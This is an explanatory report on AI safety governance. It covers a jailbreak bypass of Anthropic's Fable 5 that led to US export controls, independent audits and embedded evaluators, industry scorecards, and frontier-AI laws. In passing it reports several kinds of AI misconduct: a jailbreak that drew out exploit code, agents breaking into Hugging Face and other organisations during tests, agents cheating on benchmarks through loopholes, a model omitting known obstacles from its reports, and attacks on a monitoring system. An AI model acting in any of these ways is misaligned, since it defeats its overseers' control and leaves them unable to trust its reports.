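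Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5.

Administration officials, by contrast, told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. That would be close to a universal jailbreak, but the officials gave no technical evidence for the claim. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

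Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained with the technique, but weaker evidence of what someone else could have obtained with it. If the researchers tried it only on simple flaws, weaker models would match their results even if the technique also let Fable 5 find difficult ones. A better test would be to try the technique on flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find, and count how many Fable 5 finds. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe such a test.

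### What each side meant by "safe"

At launch, Anthropic called Fable 5 safe because it considered the residual risk acceptable. When officials challenged this, the company relied more on marginal risk. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".

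Officials were also concerned with residual risk, but tolerated much less of it. They compared Fable 5 with other models too, but by what the models could do without safeguards. One official told Axios that no other model on the market was a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Officials therefore weren't reassured that other models could find the same flaws, because they were worried about what else a user might get out of Fable 5.

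| | Anthropic | The administration |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | What the bypass produced | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| Comparison | The answers other models give | The abilities of other models |
| Meaning of "safe" | Acceptable residual risk, then low marginal risk | Residual risk, with little tolerance for a bypass |
| Response to the bypass | Keep the model on sale | Fix the problem at once or withdraw the model |

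Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Andrew Reddie, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called this standard unattainable and argued in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that it might rule out useful frontier models altogether. Anthropic similarly warned that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same rule applied to every company. The government eventually let Fable 5 return without requiring perfect safeguards, while Anthropic was still saying that people would find more jailbreaks.

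Anthropic has since written its own approach into a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes four scores: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily they can use it, and how easily they can find it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of the others.

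Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would be level 0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would presumably also be at or near level 0. The approach makes sense for flaws that attackers can already find, since defenders benefit from finding and fixing them too. But as with any measure of marginal risk, a jailbreak's rating falls when other companies release more capable models.

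### What changed before the models returned

The government first restored access to the restricted model, Mythos 5. On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use it, but his letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but export controls are mainly about who gets a technology, and the government had approved these users by name.

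Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to help the government draw up protocols and standards for the two models and to cooperate on their release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not say what those protocols would require, and he kept the right to change the list of approved users at any time.

On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick's letter listed three promises by the company, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for future models as well as Mythos and Fable. Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

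Anthropic's own account also changed. On June 12, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified only a few minor, already known flaws. On June 30, it acknowledged that the model had written exploit code in one case and announced a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. It also promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

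Although Anthropic changed its product, it did not concede that the bypass had been dangerous, and still described what the technique produced as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". The new classifier blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Moussouris had predicted this kind of problem, writing that developers could not "meaningfully" fix the weakness and that trying would only make the model less useful to defenders (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*).

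According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, Anthropic's promises to cooperate may have done more than the better classifier to persuade the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had led officials to lift the controls.

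Anthropic later relaxed the rule at the centre of the dispute. Its September model, Fable 5.1, was at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, but Anthropic designed its safeguards to let users search source code for vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had previously needed a bypass to get something similar.

### "Analyze and approve"

When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government", as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. "Alignment" here presumably means agreement among government agencies. "Approve" is harder to explain, because the review under the June order was supposed to be voluntary.

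In a narrow legal sense, there is no contradiction, because Lutnick used export law, which the order left in place. His June 12 letter was an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence to export a product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement himself and later withdrew it, and no law required Anthropic to get his approval before launching its next model.

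In practice, though, Fable 5 stayed off the market until Lutnick was satisfied. The official who spoke to Axios in June also said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew officials had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). A company can still legally decline the review, but Kessler suggested that it could be penalized for doing so.

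Kessler said the decision to restrict Anthropic was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call with Bessent and Lutnick's letter, so any test of the bypass must have been quick. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not conducted a formal review, and said the law did not require one.

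The suspension's legal basis is also in doubt. Fable 5's weights stayed on Anthropic's and its partners' servers, and customers used the model over the internet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers designed for other purposes and was on "very shaky legal ground". Courts have previously treated published computer code as protected speech, which could also cause problems for the government.

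### Caution, error or political pressure

Officials had a reasonable case for caution. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it. Anthropic had said for months that abilities like those of Mythos were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, and the British institute's progress suggested that a universal jailbreak might be possible. Officials had a few hours to decide and could not be sure that Amazon had found the most harmful use of the bypass. Suspending the model by mistake would cut off customers for a while, but leaving it on sale by mistake might let attackers break into important systems.

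But the jailbreak does not explain the whole order. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Mythos 5, which Commerce also restricted, already lacked the hacking safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, so the finding revealed nothing new about the risk from its users.

An earlier dispute better explains the restriction on Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, Herrera and Nolan wrote, citing The Washington Post. In his June 12 letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic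 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon's report may have given officials an urgent reason to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

Even if the concern about foreign access was justified, switching off both models for everyone was probably a mistake. The National Security Agency was using Mythos and was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). About 100 security professionals signed a letter against the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Commerce could have restricted foreign organisations' access to Mythos and given Anthropic a few days to repair Fable 5. That would have addressed both concerns with less disruption, although it would have left the bypass available in the meantime.

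Political hostility may also have influenced the suspension. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, the first time an American business had received that label. A judge blocked parts of these measures in March, and the government appealed. Kahn reported that an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse during the Fable dispute by consulting Moussouris. The source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", which had no bearing on whether the bypass was dangerous.

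Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Nolan. Two facts suggest it wasn't simply a vendetta. Officials had let the launch go ahead, and two weeks later they restricted GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had better relations with the White House. But they asked OpenAI in advance to limit its release, whereas they gave Anthropic 90 minutes and then threatened it with criminal penalties. Fear of powerful hacking models can explain why the government acted against both companies, and its distrust of Anthropic probably helps explain why it treated Anthropic much more harshly.

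## What independent reviewers can and cannot check

An independent test of Amazon's bypass could have settled part of the dispute over Fable 5, but testing can't determine how much risk the public should accept.

### Conformity and adequacy

A reviewer can ask whether a company follows its own standard (conformity) or whether that standard is good enough (adequacy). The hypothetical model Heron has a classifier that lets ten people a year get help growing a dangerous virus. Suppose its developer has set the limit at 20 people a year. An auditor could correctly confirm that Heron meets this standard. If ten people a year is too many, the standard is inadequate even though Heron meets it.

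A model that lied in 49% of cases on an honesty test would have met xAI's 2025 limit on lying. Anthropic, by contrast, broke its own rule by finishing a round of tests three days late, but the delay probably put nobody in danger.

An auditor checking whether a company followed its own rule mainly needs the rule, dated test results and a record of what the company decided. Whether the safeguards are good enough is partly a technical question, because a tester can show that a safeguard misses attacks the company didn't think of. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. But someone still has to decide which weaknesses are serious enough to stop a release.

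Vague rules make it hard to check even whether a company followed them. An auditor can't confirm that a company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk without first deciding how much is sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague commitments made it difficult to judge whether companies' plans were adequate and whether they had kept their promises. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed its own rule, but OpenAI and its critics could not agree on what the rule required.

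### The White House accord

Six companies agreed to outside audits on September 29, 2026, when their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
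2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it and does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

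The external auditor will mostly check whether a company meets its own standards. Business Standard reports that the auditor will assess whether a company's controls are functioning as intended. The company itself decides what they are intended to do. For example, OpenAI wants its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes. An auditor could confirm that it does without assessing whether 30 minutes is fast enough.

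The companies will largely decide what is adequate, since they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They can also choose their own auditors, because the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. Companies listed on American stock exchanges choose and pay their financial auditors too, but one outside board writes the accounting rules and another inspects the auditors, and the accord provides for neither kind of board.

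On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for putting the accord into practice, as CNA reported:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

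The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. An auditor could help by pointing out gaps in a draft, but a company could also hire one it expects to approve whatever it writes. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with outside evaluators by December, so they may have little left to do for the first deadline.

It is unclear who would act if a company missed a deadline. Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, five days after the signing of the accord. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published information giving it a role in enforcing the accord. Its officials have since met the companies to discuss the deadlines, so it at least follows their progress. The task force must report to Trump within 120 days on subjects including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches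 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

### What independence requires

A reviewer who owns no shares in a company can still depend on it in other ways. Reviewers need enough access to find what the company missed, early enough for the company to fix problems before release. They must be free to publish findings the company dislikes, and their income should not depend on pleasing it. Even with all of this, reviewers can only warn people about a dangerous model unless they also have the power to delay its release.

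Anthropic has published its own requirements for the independent evaluators who work inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists them as expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish, which does not include the power to delay a release. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike these evaluators, a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it is doing.

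Anthropic's first three evaluators have quite different terms:

| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow investigations, starting with the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Promised access "comparable to an employee's", but more limited than METR's in October |
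| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Needs Anthropic's approval | More limited rights than METR's in October |
| Power to delay a release | None announced | None announced | None announced |

METR has the most freedom. Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

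These terms followed a disagreement about outside review. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access.

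Companies have some reason to worry about leaks, since an evaluator may also work with their competitors. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other they probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR keeps the team inside Anthropic separate, so even its researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

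But the details companies keep secret can matter to safety. A model whose architecture let it do more of its reasoning without words would be harder to monitor, and an evaluator who could not see the architecture might not realise this. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies deserve credit for letting evaluators in but have fallen short of their promise of employee-like access. He also asks who will decide, after an audit, whether a company's risk assessment is good enough.

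The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR says it accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it free access to their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. METR has still publicly criticised Anthropic's August Risk Report.

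Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, has closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluations directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially.

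Accenture's experience could still be useful because it helps many businesses install AI systems, so it may know more than a research nonprofit about how customers use them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic said embedded evaluators could verify that a company was keeping its safety commitments and also find its blind spots.

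There may not be enough people to do this work at every company. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the nonprofit was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The accord requires six companies to have an external auditor by the end of December, and the shortage makes some more likely to hire firms with less expertise or more commercial ties.

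Good evaluators can't always show the public their evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used its models. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report. Readers therefore have to trust both METR and Anthropic that the conclusions are sound.

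An evaluator with employee-like access might also see drafts, schedules and messages that could show whether a company shaped its standard to fit a planned release date. Anthropic has not said whether METR's access covers launch plans, or whether METR could publish what it learned from them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees, who know which records to ask for and which tests went badly. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees could talk to evaluators.

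OpenAI confirmed on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research had found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents eventually joined the attack.

Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Nobody explained what Korbak had said or when, or put the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

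Balesni reported being accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three researchers said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company later said that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described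 in their letter. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

In both accounts, communication with outside safety groups was at least part of the reason. The accounts differ on whether the researchers broke a rule and whether OpenAI had another motive. An employee can be responsible for talking to an evaluator and still share something the company has forbidden, so Korbak's job description doesn't rule out a violation. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared or what else they did, so outsiders can't check its account.

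Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That does not seem to have happened, since OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, including METR. The effect on other employees is harder to measure. Employees who don't know why three colleagues lost their jobs may tell evaluators as little as possible, even if OpenAI never intended this. The private interviews METR proposed would help, provided companies also tell their staff clearly what they may discuss.

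### Outside scorecards

Reviewers without access to a company can still grade what it publishes. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gathered public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Seven experts then used this evidence to grade nine companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The results for the five American companies were:

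| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |

For the "existential safety" grade, the panel judged by its own standards whether a company is preparing adequately to keep much more powerful AI under control. Several panel members are prominent critics of the industry. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and Nathan Calvin of Encode disputed OpenAI's reading of its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and a different panel might have graded less harshly.

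Some of the panel's criticisms don't depend much on such opinions. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and noted that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

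Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks in more detail, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and the software company Cohere came last at 8%. They calculated that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that companies could improve a lot just by copying one another.

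All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. This supports the complaint that words such as "acceptable" are too vague, although Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study examined companies' written promises, and a company might do more or less than it promised. It also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so Anthropic's score may have changed.

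The closest equivalent for conformity is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of promises companies made in 2023. It divides eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looks for public evidence that each of 16 companies kept them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three questions. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and a company might keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies also developed few models of their own.

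All of the accord's six signatories except xAI had made those earlier promises. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a way to monitor whether companies kept those promises, and recommended precise commitments that the public could verify. The 2026 accord adds an auditor, but the public still won't be able to verify much unless companies publish the auditor's findings.

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tests the models themselves. It launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures how often an AI agent cheats, for example by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety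 Gaps Between AI Models*.

These differences are large, and the companies' own system cards can't show them because each company chooses its own tests. But a model that rarely cheats can still be dishonest in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, yet in OpenAI's own tests it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The ranking also depends on the risk being tested. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on a test of hidden malicious instructions, where attackers succeeded against them less than 3% of the time within 15 attempts.

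Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls the findings, but it has commercial and personal ties to companies it ranks. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The work with Nvidia does not seem to have helped Nvidia's models, which did badly on several tests. Other testers could check OpenAI's good result by repeating the experiment, an advantage the tracker has over an expert's grade.

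No company is known to have promised to keep a model's cheating on this benchmark below a particular rate. A model that cheats half the time can therefore meet its developer's standard, and the tracker's results are evidence about whether that standard is adequate.

### Reviews that come before a release

Most of these scorecards came too late to affect the release of the models they covered. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Wang and colleagues published their study more than seven months after their evidence cutoff. Stelling and colleagues graded policies rather than models. A company might write a stricter policy in response to a bad grade, which could delay a later model, but there is no sign that this has happened.

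Gray Swan's tracker appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, but it could affect future releases if developers ran the same tests beforehand and did not want to come last. Kolter hopes for such a "race to the top." A company could also train its models to do well on the 25 scenarios without making them more honest elsewhere, so Gray Swan will need to keep changing the scenarios.

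METR's reviews of the August Risk Report, published on October 20 and November 5, covered models that Anthropic was already using. METR, CAISI and CAISI's British counterpart also test some models before release. METR published its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol on the day OpenAI opened the limited preview, and its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic released the model. The companies could have acted on METR's findings before then, but the public learned about them only after the companies had decided to release the models.

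METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the most capable models they were using internally, including the models' unedited reasoning. Evaluators with this earlier access can raise a problem before the company has promised customers a release date, when a delay is less disruptive.

SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of an outside test changing a model before release. OpenAI repaired the model's refusals within a week of the test. This could have delayed the release by about a week, although OpenAI may have been able to make the repair while it finished other work. SecureBio had no power to delay the release, so OpenAI could also have launched the unrepaired version and relied on its classifiers.

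## Who should set the meaning of "safe"

SecureBio could only advise OpenAI to repair GPT-6.2 Astra. California and the European Union can punish a company that breaks their laws on frontier models, and New York will soon be able to do the same. Even under these laws, developers write much of the safety standard themselves.

### Laws already on the books

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those earning over $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

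California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but the law lets each company choose its own thresholds and decide how much risk is acceptable. The state can therefore penalize a company for ignoring its own safety framework, but not for writing a weak one that covers the required subjects.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have given courts a standard that no company had written, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier safety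 bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to comply. A company can sign the code or show in some other way that it meets the law. Under the code, each company sets and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk, and promises not to go ahead if a model fails them. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can disagree with the company's judgement. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

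| Law | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Largest fine | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | The company at first, but the Commission can overrule it | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |

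The EU's fines can be much larger than California's. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue (an invented figure) could owe the EU $900 million. California's $1 million fine would equal about 18 minutes of that company's revenue.

The Commission may soon show how it will use these powers. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January over the models that attacked outside organisations during tests. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the Commission had received the replies on November 24, and that it wanted to know whether the incidents had affected European companies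 and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts some research but also requires developers to reduce risks that arise while they are building their most capable models. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, two companies could run equally careless tests and only the one whose model did so would face a penalty. OpenAI may also point out that its models broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

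### An incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until its safeguards miss fewer than 0.5% of dangerous requests, and another promises only "appropriate" safeguards. If the first releases a model whose safeguards miss 0.8% and the second releases one whose safeguards miss 3%, only the first has clearly broken its promise, although its model is safer.

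A company deciding whether to make a strict promise can compare the benefit, G, with the expected cost of breaking it. If the probability of an accidental breach is p, and each breach costs F in fines, legal fees and bad press, the promise is worthwhile only when G > pF. With G at $3 million and p at 10%, the company should make the promise if a breach costs $10 million, but not if a new law raises that cost to $50 million.

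Some evidence suggests companies are responding to this incentive. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Mowshowitz takes as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. OpenAI also has a separate framework for legal purposes. There can be innocent reasons for having two frameworks, since a law may cover subjects that a company's own policy doesn't. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it blamed competition, and it had discussed the problem of rivals in its policy for years.

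The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows the incentive more directly. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 only because OpenAI had published a specific clause about misalignment, and a company with no such clause would have been harder to accuse.

Reputation can instead favor strict promises. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This increases G, the benefit of a strict promise, but mostly for promises that job candidates notice, and few engineers are likely to choose an employer for the wording of its insider-theft standard.

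Lawmakers could also set minimum requirements for every framework, so that a company could not escape liability by promising almost nothing. The company would still have little legal reason to promise more than the minimum, so it matters a great deal who sets it.

### Leaving the decision to companies

The argument for letting companies define "safe" has four premises:

1. Whoever understands a model best should judge whether it is safe.
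2. The developer understands it best.
3. Rules written by anyone else will soon be out of date.
4. A developer that makes a bad decision will pay for it.

The second premise is mostly true. OpenAI has Astra's training records, its internal tests and the staff who built it, and nobody outside the company can match that. But the developer's knowledge has gaps. OpenAI took six days to notice that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and outsiders found weaknesses in its monitoring.

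The third premise has good support, because legislatures are slow to correct a bad rule. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that research could take decades to produce mature methods of managing AI risk, so he wanted companies to start with imperfect commitments. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on whether companies revise their frameworks and resolve the open questions in them. His argument supports letting companies go first, but it does not show that they should have the final say once the methods have improved. He also wanted policymakers to encourage the process.

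The first premise is the weakest because it combines a technical question with a moral one. A surgeon may know that an operation has a 2% chance of killing the patient, but the patient decides whether to accept that risk. Similarly, a developer may know how likely a model is to help someone make a virus, but that knowledge doesn't establish how much risk the public should have to accept.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, relies mainly on the fourth premise. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He added that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, and that trading some power for reliability was good business after the Hugging Face break-in.

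A company has a strong incentive to prevent harm to its customers. If its agent deletes a customer's payroll records, it will hear about it quickly and may lose the account. The incentive is weaker for a disaster, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $50 billion, but the most that the company's owners can expect to lose is $15 billion. If releasing the model early would earn them $20 billion, they could expect to profit even though the expected loss to society is more than twice what they would earn.

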